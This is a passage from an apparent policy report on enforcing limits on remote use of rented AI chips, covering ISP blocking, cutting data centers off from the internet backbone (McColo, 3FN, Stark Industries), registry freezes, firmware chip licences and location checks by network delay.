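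People who got round the ban make its effect look smaller than it was. If they did so completely and immediately, then

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who lost access

where c is the share who got round it. If c were 30%, for example, an 8.7% average fall would mean a fall of 12.4% among those who actually lost ChatGPT. Nobody knows the true value of c, and this correction can't explain why the studies disagree about whether output rose or fell. They are weak evidence that losing the service did lasting harm to programmers' work. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built partly by OpenAI, also remained available in Italy throughout.

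### Objections from network operators

The i2Coalition argues that network operators should not have to block content, because a block leaves the content online and often harms unrelated companies. It also warns that a government which builds a blocking system for one purpose will later use it for another. Piracy Shield supports that warning. It began with football. A change in the law then extended the blocking duty to VPN companies and public resolvers anywhere in the world, and in March 2025 AGCOM extended the system to films and television series.

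The i2Coalition has a commercial interest in the argument because it speaks for companies that would bear much of the cost of blocking and could lose customers through overblocking. Its report also says that Piracy Shield has no mechanism for contesting an order, although the procedure for lifting blocks had by then existed for months. But academic researchers share some of its concerns. Sommese and colleagues conclude that AGCOM should stop blocking addresses and should block names only as a last resort, for the length of a live event. They also point out that ISPs receive no compensation for blocking, and that an attacker who gained access to the platform could try to block an essential national service.

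Cloudflare has fought Piracy Shield in court. AGCOM fined it €14 million for failing to carry out a blocking order, and Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet*, by Nemeroff and Terrell, explains the company's appeal. Cloudflare objects that private companies choose what to block without a judge's approval. The regional administrative court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's case in July 2026, and the company said it would appeal again, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Infrastructure companies disagree on the issue. Tom Leighton, the head of Cloudflare's competitor Akamai, said after the fine that stopping piracy has nothing to do with free speech.

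In February 2026, Cloudflare restricted Italian access to a well-known piracy site after an order from a Milan court. Calcio e Finanza's *Cloudflare ha iniziato a bloccare i siti che diffondono contenuti illegali* (2026) reports that Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, took this as proof that critics had been wrong to call such blocking impossible. The case shows that Cloudflare can block one of its own customers, but an ISP dropping traffic to a Cloudflare address may not know which customer the traffic is for. An ISP blocking a cloud provider's shared address would have the same problem.

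### Companies that rent chips

Most evidence on blocking concerns large audiences, many of whom will give up if a site is too hard to reach. A company that spends millions on chips can afford to find another route. Nscale earned $24 million from Spring in 2025. If another route to the chips cost Spring $100,000 a year, an invented but generous figure for a line between two offices, it would add about 0.4% to that amount. Many companies already have VPNs and private lines, so the extra cost could be close to nothing.

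On the other hand, a company is easier to punish than a football fan. It has an office, bank accounts, contracts and employees who may not want to break the law for it. A company that expects to lose its assets or see its managers prosecuted might stop using the chips even if it could easily get round the block.

In that case, though, the deterrent is the penalty, and a government could threaten it without involving ISPs. A block might still help investigators, since a company that has seen a blocking notice can't easily claim it didn't know about the restriction.

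Blocking would probably affect individuals and small firms more than large customers, who are more likely to arrange another route. But most rentals by individuals and small firms are too small for the US licence rule to cover.

Blocking could be more effective against a restricted company that uses its rented chips to run a public chatbot. The company can arrange a way around the block for its own engineers, but it can't easily do so for millions of customers, so it would lose some of them and their revenue. Telegram kept its Russian users partly by moving its traffic, which spared them much of the trouble of getting around the block themselves. A chatbot company could try the same, and the ISPs would again have to decide how much of a shared cloud to block.

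### Blocking as a supplement

ISP blocking is most defensible as an addition to checks by cloud providers, for use when a provider refuses to cooperate. Suppose a data center openly rents chips to restricted companies and its own government won't intervene. Another country could have its ISPs block the data center within hours, without the operator's help, and lift the block if the operator changed its policy. If the data center had its own IP addresses, the block would affect few unrelated services. The operator would lose some of its lawful customers in that country, which would give it a reason to cooperate.

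Checks before and after a block would reduce the damage. France's older system for sports streams required the regulator to verify each request, and every block expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why there have been few complaints of overblocking there. They also recommend telling the owner of a blocked address immediately and publishing the list of blocked addresses so that others can find mistakes. These safeguards would suit data centers better than football matches, which are over in two hours. A cluster stays in the same building for years, so officials could spend a day checking who uses its addresses.

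Even a carefully checked block covers only the subscribers of ISPs that apply it. Singapore itself would have to order a block on Spring's engineers. China could block connections from Chinese offices to chips abroad, but it has little reason to help enforce American limits on its own companies. The uneven blocking of Russian media within the EU suggests that even governments with a common policy would leave gaps.

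All traffic from people using the chips at Glomfjord has to enter the same site, so the Norwegian government would not need to find every country they connect from.

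## Disconnecting a data center from the backbone

A data center connects to the internet through a limited number of links, and the company at the other end of each link can switch that link off. But a site that loses one supplier can look for another, and its owner can sometimes carry on under a new name. Since 2008, network operators and governments have cut off several hosting companies, which rent out servers much as cloud providers rent out chips. Some of these disconnections worked within hours, but few had a lasting effect.

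### How a site loses its links

Most data centers pay one or more backbone operators for transit. An operator can end the service by closing the port where the site's cable enters its equipment, or by shutting down the BGP session over which the two networks exchange routes. Either takes an engineer a few minutes, but the decision can take much longer because the operator has a contract to honour and may want a court order before breaking it. Once disconnected, the site has to buy transit from someone else. If other operators already have equipment in the building, a technician may only have to run a cable between two rooms. At a remote site, an operator may have to lay new fibre, which can take months.

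Losing a peer usually matters less than losing a transit supplier. A peer carries traffic only for itself and its own customers, so if it disconnects, the site's packets can normally take a longer path through a transit supplier. Many peers meet at internet exchanges, buildings where networks plug into a shared switch. The company that runs the exchange could close the site's port and end many peerings at once.

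Networks with no direct link to the site can reject its routes. Each network that uses BGP includes an identifying number, called an autonomous system number, in its announcements. Other networks can set their routers to ignore announcements that contain the site's number or addresses. Their customers then lose their route to the site, as do any smaller networks that have no other provider. The site can respond by using new addresses or by having another network announce the old ones. A customer's private line to the data center also keeps working, because it doesn't depend on public BGP announcements.

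Five regional registries allocate IP addresses and network numbers. RIPE NCC, a Dutch association, does this for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. A registry can delete a site's entry, but it doesn't control the routers, and networks that still accept the site's announcements will keep delivering its packets. A registry has more influence through the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records showing which network may announce which addresses. Many large networks automatically reject announcements that contradict a record. To trigger these rejections, the registry would have to publish a record that contradicts the site's announcements. Deleting the site's existing record wouldn't be enough, since networks generally accept announcements for which no record exists.

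| Measure | Who decides | Speed once decided | How the site can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending transit | Each backbone operator serving the site | Minutes | Buy transit elsewhere |
| Ending peering | Each peer, or an exchange's operator | Minutes | Send the traffic through a transit supplier |
| Rejecting routes | Each network for itself | Minutes to hours | Use new addresses or another network's number |
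| Deleting the registry entry | The regional registry | Little immediate effect | Keep using the addresses |
| Contradicting the RPKI record | The regional registry | Hours, at networks that check | Use other addresses |

A data center that holds its own IP addresses can take them to a new internet provider, and its users may notice only a short outage. If the addresses belong to the old provider, the data center loses them along with the service. That hurts an online shop with thousands of customers, but a company renting a cluster only has to give its engineers the new address.

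### How many companies have to act

Suppose a data center has five suppliers and a government asks all of them to stop serving it. If each complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n suppliers comply is

pⁿ

If each of a data center's five suppliers has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one link survives, which may be all a remote user needs. The chance that every supplier complies would be 81% with two suppliers and only 12% with twenty.

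The suppliers' decisions may be less independent than this if they all receive the same binding order. Suppose that a court issues the order, that it survives legal challenge with probability 0.9, and that each supplier then obeys with probability 0.99. Any given supplier still complies with a probability of about 0.89, but the chance that all five do is now

0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86

The suppliers also share the risk of failure, because all five can reconnect the site if the court withdraws the order. If the request is voluntary, each supplier that leaves gives the others more reason to stay, because the site becomes a more valuable customer for them.

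*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* describes uneven blocking in the EU, which shows that a common legal basis doesn't guarantee uniform action. An effective order would have to name the networks and addresses involved and set a time for the disconnection.

The government can find many of the suppliers in public data. Bellingcat's *Using Open Source Internet Routing Tools to Monitor a Sanctioned Russian Bank* (2024) explains how to trace the intermediaries that connect a network to the largest backbones. It infers that the network pays them, since they have no reason to carry its traffic for free. But the method shows only the routes that incoming traffic takes. Outgoing traffic may take other routes, and private lines don't appear.

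A small hosting company may have only two suppliers of internet connectivity. A large cloud provider may own long-distance fibre and exchange traffic with hundreds of networks in dozens of cities, so no outside company can isolate it. A government would instead order the cloud provider to disconnect one building from its network. If the provider refused, the only network measure left would be to order those hundreds of networks to disconnect from the provider, which would cut off every hospital and bank that used its services. Specialised providers of AI chips probably fall between these extremes.

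A data center can be easier to isolate than its number of contracts with network operators suggests, because several operators may lease capacity in the same cable. Some countries also send nearly all their international traffic through one cable landing station or one national carrier. A government with authority over that carrier can cut a data center's foreign links with a single order, and the carrier can block only the data center's addresses, leaving the rest of the country online. A foreign government would still need the carrier's cooperation.

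### McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California that got its internet connection from two suppliers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Its customers ran fake pharmacies and the control servers of several botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Complaints to McColo achieved little. The journalist Brian Krebs, then at the Washington Post, took his findings to the two suppliers. Both disconnected McColo, and it went offline on 11 November 2008.

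Spam fell immediately after the disconnection. Claburn (2008), in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*, reported an average of 11.9 spam messages a second over the next 24 hours, down 60% from 30.1 the month before. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British ISP with about 150,000 customers. For some of these customers, the ISP rejected mail sent to addresses that didn't exist. It rejected 900,000 such messages on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterwards. The volume of legitimate mail hardly changed, so a general fault in email delivery can't explain the fall.

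According to Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, a bandwidth reseller reconnected McColo four days later, on 15 November, through the European network Telia. The hijacked computers sent spam again until Telia cancelled the route a few hours later.

After McColo's suppliers disconnected it, the botnet operators who had been its customers went elsewhere. They needed only new control servers, because the computers that sent the spam were scattered around the world and still infected. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent it, but that the total had since returned to its earlier level.

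### The court order against 3FN

In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court to disconnect a hosting company called Pricewert, which traded as 3FN. The company had an Oregon address, overseas owners and servers in Silicon Valley. The FTC relied on Section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair business practices, and Section 13(b), which lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction. The FTC argued that hosting botnet controllers, spyware and child abuse images harmed consumers and was therefore unfair.

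The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) took effect without notice to 3FN because the judge found that the company would probably move its data or warn its customers if notified. The order required 3FN's network suppliers to deny it internet access, suspend the addresses they had assigned to it and not reassign them. Data centers had to unplug 3FN's servers, secure the rooms and cancel the company's access passes. FTC agents could enter the buildings to check compliance.

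Under the order's definitions, any supplier that knew of the order and kept serving 3FN would count as 3FN's representative and fall under the same prohibitions. Every supplier therefore faced the same legal risk if it stayed. A common order like this makes suppliers' decisions to comply less independent of one another.

The FTC soon announced that the suppliers and data centers had disconnected the servers. According to FindLaw, more than 15,000 websites went down, and the FTC had never tried to stop a large ISP and hosting service in this way. That figure doesn't show how many were lawful. In *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider*, Robertson (2009) expected "a short-lived victory" because cybercriminals are good at getting back online.

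The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2009), issued on 15 June, extended the ban. A year later the FTC (2010) reported that the court had made the ban permanent and had appointed a receiver to sell 3FN's assets. 3FN's owners had lost access to their servers, whereas McColo still had its servers when it found a new supplier. The court could cut off that access because the servers and the companies serving them were in the United States. If they had been in a country that ignored American court orders, the FTC could have acted only against the American networks further along the route.

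### Cogent and Lumen leave Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two large American backbone operators, Cogent and Lumen, decided to stop serving Russian customers. Cogent's plan became public on 4 March. Its customers included Rostelecom, the state-owned carrier (Campbell and Gahnberg, 2022). Lumen initially stopped new sales and ended its contract with one Russian financial institution. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported on 8 March that Lumen would disconnect its network because of growing security risks in Russia.

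Kentik (2022), which monitors internet traffic, ranked Lumen as the leading international transit provider to Russia. Lumen's customers included Rostelecom and all three major mobile operators. Lumen called its business in Russia "extremely small", but it may have been describing what it sold inside the country, while Russian carriers bought transit from it abroad. Kentik also expected that Lumen might carry more Russian traffic after Cogent left, which would have partly offset Cogent's withdrawal.

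ThousandEyes, another monitoring company, reported that Rostelecom was still announcing routes to Cogent, Lumen and Telia on 8 March. Its analysts concluded that no single transit provider could cut Russia off, partly because Russian ISPs also connect to foreign networks at exchange points outside the country.

Later measurements show some withdrawal. CircleID's *How Is Russia Connected to the Wider Internet* (2022) counts the links that three large backbones gained and lost with Russian networks between 1 February and 19 March:

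| Backbone | Links added | Links removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Lumen | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Arelion (formerly Telia's carrier business) | 6 | 13 | −7 |

Cogent and Lumen are the only carriers reported in that article to have publicly limited their services, but Arelion lost more links than either, so ordinary turnover may explain some of the changes. The counts also ignore capacity, so losing one link to Rostelecom counts the same as losing one to a small regional ISP. Transit contracts usually run for a year, so some of the effect might have come later, when customers would otherwise have renewed.

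Cogent and Lumen acted voluntarily and at different times, and their customers still had other suppliers. A data center in a large country with many foreign links could likewise stay online after losing two backbones.

### Stark Industries

In 2025, the EU sanctioned the hosting company Stark Industries Solutions, accusing it of enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks and information manipulation. Stark was founded in Britain two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and belonged to two Moldovan brothers who also ran its parent company, PQ.Hosting. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, traces how Stark's resources moved before and after the sanctions.

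| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Stark makes most of its transfers of address ranges to UFO Hosting, a Russian company founded in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
| 13–16 May | A new Moldovan organisation, PQ Hosting Plus, joins the address registry and takes over Stark's network number |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers |
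| 29 May | PQ.Hosting becomes THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans, and address ranges begin to move there |
| 24 June | WorkTitans gets its own network number |

Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective, finding no significant or lasting disruption. webhosting.today (2026) reports that researchers matched technical fingerprints from the servers under the old and new network numbers and found the same hardware, so the machines had apparently stayed in place.

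KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points to another gap. Stark had two main connections to the internet, and the sanctions affected only one of them, PQ.Hosting. The other was MIRhosting, an ISP in the Netherlands. (Krebs describes PQ.Hosting itself as sanctioned. Recorded Future reproduces the details of the EU's entries, which cover only Stark and the brothers, so its account is probably the more accurate.)

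By September 2025, WorkTitans connected to the internet only through MIRhosting, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Its registry entry, which Recorded Future reprints, had named ten networks as possible suppliers, including Cogent. A government that relied on the registry might have sent orders to nine companies that carried none of WorkTitans' traffic.

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial investigators arrested two men connected with WorkTitans and MIRhosting, searched several premises, including two data centers, and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting told customers that their data was lost. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2026), one Dutch company is alleged to have acted as a front for the sanctioned parties, and the other to have connected the first company's servers to the internet. MIRhosting suspended its service to WorkTitans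 after the reports.

The founder of MIRhosting denies evading sanctions and says WorkTitans had received the hardware and customers before the sanctions appeared. The registry records show address ranges moving to WorkTitans only after 29 May, but they don't show when it received the servers.

The first Stark measure failed because the company it named could transfer its resources to others. The Dutch seizure took the machines themselves, which nobody could rename or transfer by updating a registry.

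### Freezing addresses without withdrawing them

RIPE NCC, which registered Stark's addresses, must comply with EU sanctions because it is a Dutch association. Breaking the sanctions can bring fines and up to five years in prison, according to CENTR, an association of domain name registries. RIPE NCC began freezing sanctioned members' resources in 2020, starting with two members in Iran and one in Syria. In December 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that addresses count as economic resources that RIPE NCC must freeze. The ministry mainly wanted to stop new allocations and transfers, and it saw no need to deregister the addresses.

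A frozen member can keep using its addresses but can't transfer them or obtain more. RIPE NCC applies the same restrictions to members that don't cooperate with its checks or can't provide the documents it needs, and calls these cases "on hold". RIPE NCC's *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) lists 25 frozen holders and 16 on hold, with about 4.8 million IPv4 addresses between them. Two Iranian members on hold account for 90% of those addresses. All 41 holders are legally registered in Iran, Russia, Belarus or Syria, so none is a British, Moldovan or Dutch company of the kind Stark used.

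Recorded Future argues that sanctions on companies like Stark will fail without "meaningful intervention" by RIPE NCC. A freeze imposed on 20 May 2025 would have come too late for the network number, which had moved to PQ Hosting Plus by 16 May. It might have stopped the later transfers to WorkTitans, but only if RIPE NCC had treated PQ Hosting Plus as covered by the sanctions.

Others have criticised the Dutch government. NL Times' *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic* reports that from September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether sanctions required it to block internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The Dutch government took until 2023 to answer, and decided that the sanctions didn't require this.

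In 2022, Ukraine asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members. RIPE NCC (2022) refused, saying that it follows Dutch law and policies developed by the internet community, and that neither allowed this. The EU has since exempted some resources that telecommunications need from its financial sanctions on Russia. According to RIPE NCC's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*, the exemption covers addresses and network numbers.

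A technical argument also supports RIPE NCC's restraint. Withdrawing addresses doesn't stop the old holder from announcing them, and if the registry gives them to someone else, both networks may compete for the same traffic. The case for freezing transfers is stronger than for withdrawing addresses, because Stark relied on transfers to keep its addresses out of the sanctioned company's name. Neither measure would disconnect a data center that kept its addresses, suppliers and name.

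### A list of sanctioned networks

Some engineers wanted a measure between doing nothing and disconnecting a country. On 10 March 2022, Bill Woodcock of the internet infrastructure nonprofit Packet Clearing House, Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis and about three dozen others published *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*. They opposed cutting off a whole population, which would leave people with only their own government's account of a war. They also thought governments shouldn't force registries and similar bodies to impose sanctions.

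The signatories proposed that a small group from the internet community should decide which military and propaganda networks to sanction. The group would publish those networks' addresses and domain names in formats that routers and DNS resolvers could read automatically, and any network operator could choose to apply the list. Operators already share lists of spammers and botnets this way, so the proposal needed no new technology.

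The signatories also considered having registries alter RPKI records. They thought this would be quick, precise and fairly effective, but rejected it because networks might stop using RPKI if registries used it to enforce sanctions. That would make it easier for attackers to divert traffic everywhere. The same objection would apply to using RPKI against an AI data center.

In *The role of Internet governance in sanctions* (2022), a thread on a mailing list for network operators, Woodcock wrote that the proposed sanctions list would be empty "99% of the time". A reply objected that terms such as "international norms" and "consensus-driven process" were too vague and that the plan was nowhere near ready for use. The objection was serious because a company on the sanctions list could lose its business without breaking any particular law.

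The project later narrowed its scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Sanctions Impact Internet Operators* covers Woodcock's 2022 presentation of the Internet Sanctions Project at the DEF CON 30 security conference. By then, the project aimed to give ISPs a usable list of network resources belonging to people and organisations that governments had already sanctioned. Governments would make the legal decision, which partly answered the complaint about vague standards. It is unclear how many networks have used the list.

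A list of this kind would work better against a data center than against a spammer, because the building stays where it is and its suppliers are fairly easy to monitor. Someone would have to update the list whenever the site changed its network addresses. If the list is voluntary, a single supplier that ignores it may be enough to keep the site online.

### An AI data center compared with a spam host

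Spring's 2,304 B200s would fill 288 of the usual eight-chip servers. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, these would need about 4 megawatts of power, plus cooling. A spammer cut off from McColo could rent a few ordinary servers from another company the same week, but Spring would have to find another data center with thousands of free B200s and an operator willing to rent them. A disconnection that held would therefore delay Spring far longer than the spammer.

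But Stark's servers apparently didn't move either. The business survived because it kept a supplier and transferred its resources to companies the sanctions didn't name. An AI data center could try the same, and its complicated ownership might help. An order would be harder to escape if it covered all the equipment at a site, whoever owned it, and barred every network from connecting to the building. Officials could prepare such an order in advance, because a large data center takes months or years to build and its power supply is hard to hide.

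An AI customer is harder to isolate completely than a spammer, whose control servers have to stay in contact with thousands of machines in a botnet. An engineer supervising a training run sends and receives very little data, so an ordinary office broadband line or a satellite terminal could carry the engineer's commands and, given a day or so, a finished model. These small links would still work if every large cable into the building were cut. Inspectors would need access to the building to find them, and even if they cut those links too, the chips could keep training and staff could carry the results out on disks.

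Like blocking, disconnection would do the most harm to a company running a public chatbot, because a small leftover link couldn't carry the traffic of millions of users. The company could restore the service on other chips, but only if it had a copy of the model elsewhere and could rent enough computing power.

How easily a data center can be disconnected depends more on its host country than on the number of cables serving it. If Norway wanted to stop Spring's use of the Glomfjord chips, it could order every network serving the site to disconnect it within hours, then send inspectors to look for other links. If the host country protected the data center, foreign backbones could refuse its traffic, but domestic networks could still reach it and might relay its traffic through a country that hadn't joined the cutoff. Sanctions could also deter lenders and chip suppliers, although a state-owned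 site might not depend on either.

Disconnection is most useful to a cooperative host government as a first step. It quickly stops outsiders from giving the chips new instructions or copying large files out, and operators can reverse it if the authorities have made a mistake. It also gives officers time to reach the building and switch off the machines, which backbone operators cannot do.

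## Making chips depend on a network connection

A disconnected cluster can keep training because its chips don't need outside permission to run. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop or slow down unless they regularly receive a signed message from a regulator. A government could then end a computation in another country by withholding the message, without sending anyone to the building. A milder proposal would only check where each chip is. By December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

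### Renewable licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence check that runs in a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts before any other program. The regulator signs licences with a private key, which is a secret number. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.

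When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence. It verifies that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. It then records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If there is none, it stays stopped.

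Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second, that would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds, or 6.4 days

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that licences could be based on counts of arithmetic operations or memory transfers instead, and that a chip could keep working at reduced capacity after its licence expires.

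Petrie's Offline Licensing design doesn't need a live connection. An operator could email its chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences from a disk, so cutting the site's cables wouldn't stop the chips as long as the regulator kept issuing licences.

Petrie also describes a version for chips that can't securely record which licences they have used. The chip sends a request containing a random number and runs only after receiving a signed reply to it. The operator can't collect replies in advance, because nobody knows the next random number. This comes closer to making the chip depend on a network connection, but that connection can be very slow. At an assumed 500 bytes per chip, requests from all of Spring's 2,304 B200s would total about 1.2 megabytes, which a 10 Mbit/s line carries in about a second. Under either version, withholding the regulator's approval stops the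 chips far more reliably than cutting a cable does.

### The length of a licence

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the regulator decides to stop a data center. It can't recall licences it has already issued, so some chips could run for up to 30 more days. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, the chips would run for an average of 15 more days. An operator with two spare licences for each chip could continue for up to 90 days, about as long as the training run of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model.

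Accidental outages can stop chips that are doing lawful work. If a site loses contact with the regulator for more than 30 days and has no spare licences, all its chips stop. A shorter outage stops any chip whose licence runs out during it. If expiry dates are evenly spread, a three-day outage would stop a tenth of the chips.

Shorter licences let the regulator act sooner but make accidental stoppages more likely. With one-day licences, a refusal to renew would take effect within a day. However, a broken cable that took two days to repair would stop every chip at the site unless the operator had another way to fetch licences.

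The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. Petrie's most secure way to record used licences is to permanently burn tiny fuses in the chip. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence used one, a chip with a five-year life would need 61 fuses for 30-day licences and 1,826 for one-day licences. Restarts would use up more fuses, because a chip in this design loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off.

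Spare licences protect lawful users from outages, but they also let an operator prepare for the regulator refusing to issue more. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so an operator could save them for years. The regulator could reduce this risk by issuing new licences only after a chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

### Tampering and the signing keys

The simplest attack would be to replace the firmware with a version that doesn't check licences. Many chips prevent this by running only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and by refusing versions older than a recorded minimum. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has both protections. But an operator can keep exploiting a flaw in a signed version by never installing a later one. The scheme also depends on operators installing the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests making installation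 a condition of the warranty or of future chip purchases, but this would have little effect on smugglers.

A firmware check can't stop someone from altering the chip physically. Petrie hopes such attacks will be too delicate or expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. If altering a chip took a technician an hour, one person would need about 58 working weeks to alter Spring's 2,304 B200s, but ten people would need only about six. The defence would depend on the work being slow, risky to the chip or reliant on rare equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes regular signatures, says such measures would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but are not meant to provide perfect security.

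Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two out of three regulators, so that a thief would have to steal two keys. The manufacturer's key needs equal protection, because someone who has it can sign firmware that skips the licence check. Petrie would let manufacturers deliver licences but not decide who gets them, since refusing a customer could hurt their business.

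Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one would take six. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives restrictions built into chips its lowest readiness rating, for technology that lacks even working prototypes.

Even a tamper-proof licence would apply to a chip, not its user. To stop Spring, a regulator would still need customer checks to learn which chips it rents, and a willing cloud provider could then suspend Spring's account without using the licences. Chip licences would be more useful against a provider that refused to act, as long as its chips had the licensing firmware.

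### Location checks by network delay

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply after a measured round trip, then

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

so a 10 ms round trip means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, so a regulator that can't rule out a radio link would have to allow 1,500 km.

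The calculation gives only a maximum distance because a reply can't travel faster than light but can be delayed for many reasons. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold packets in queues, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum at fibre speed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how to narrow down the location by measuring from several places. Each measurement gives a circle around a server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

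The chip also has to prove its identity, or another computer near the server (called a landmark server) could answer for it. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique private key for this purpose. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature. If the key can't be copied out of the chip, a quick reply with a valid signature shows that this chip is nearby.

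The required accuracy depends on the country. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore would show that a chip wasn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a server there would have to receive the reply in under 2 ms, which would require both the server and the chip to be close to the network's main junctions.

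Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. They also describe several ways to defeat the location check. An operator could slow the replies to make the result inconclusive, or use unusually fast private lines to make a distant chip look closer. Using faster lines works only if the regulator assumed slower, ordinary internet routes. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a particular site and placing more servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

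A chip can't respond to a check over the network while it is in a crate, a warehouse, or a disconnected data center. A government that cut a site's links would therefore lose its own means of checking that the chips were still there.

The check locates the chip, so it can't show where a remote customer is. The B200s at Glomfjord would pass because they are in Norway, as the operator says, even if the person using them is in Beijing. Location checks help enforce rules on shipping chips, but they limit remote use only indirectly, by showing which data center has the chips and therefore which operator to question.

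### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Developers have demonstrated a basic delay-based location check on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has been developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay to Nvidia's servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia also offers software called Fleet Intelligence. Operators install a program on their servers that sends data on their chips' identity, location and condition to an Nvidia service. When Nvidia first described the software, it was optional and couldn't change how the chips worked. The general release in May 2026 could list an operator's chips by site and check their integrity.

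On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers to check that chips are where they should be. However, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for providers that don't comply.

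The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of check on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

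Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

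Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would add a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, including on-site audits, statements from trusted companies and delay-based checks. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. If the department counted companies that rent chips as end users, the record would help it find remote customers, which location checks can't do.

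Huizenga's text also states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) Under the same clause, the bill does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause doesn't prohibit any of these measures, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so the text would not itself ban renewable licences.

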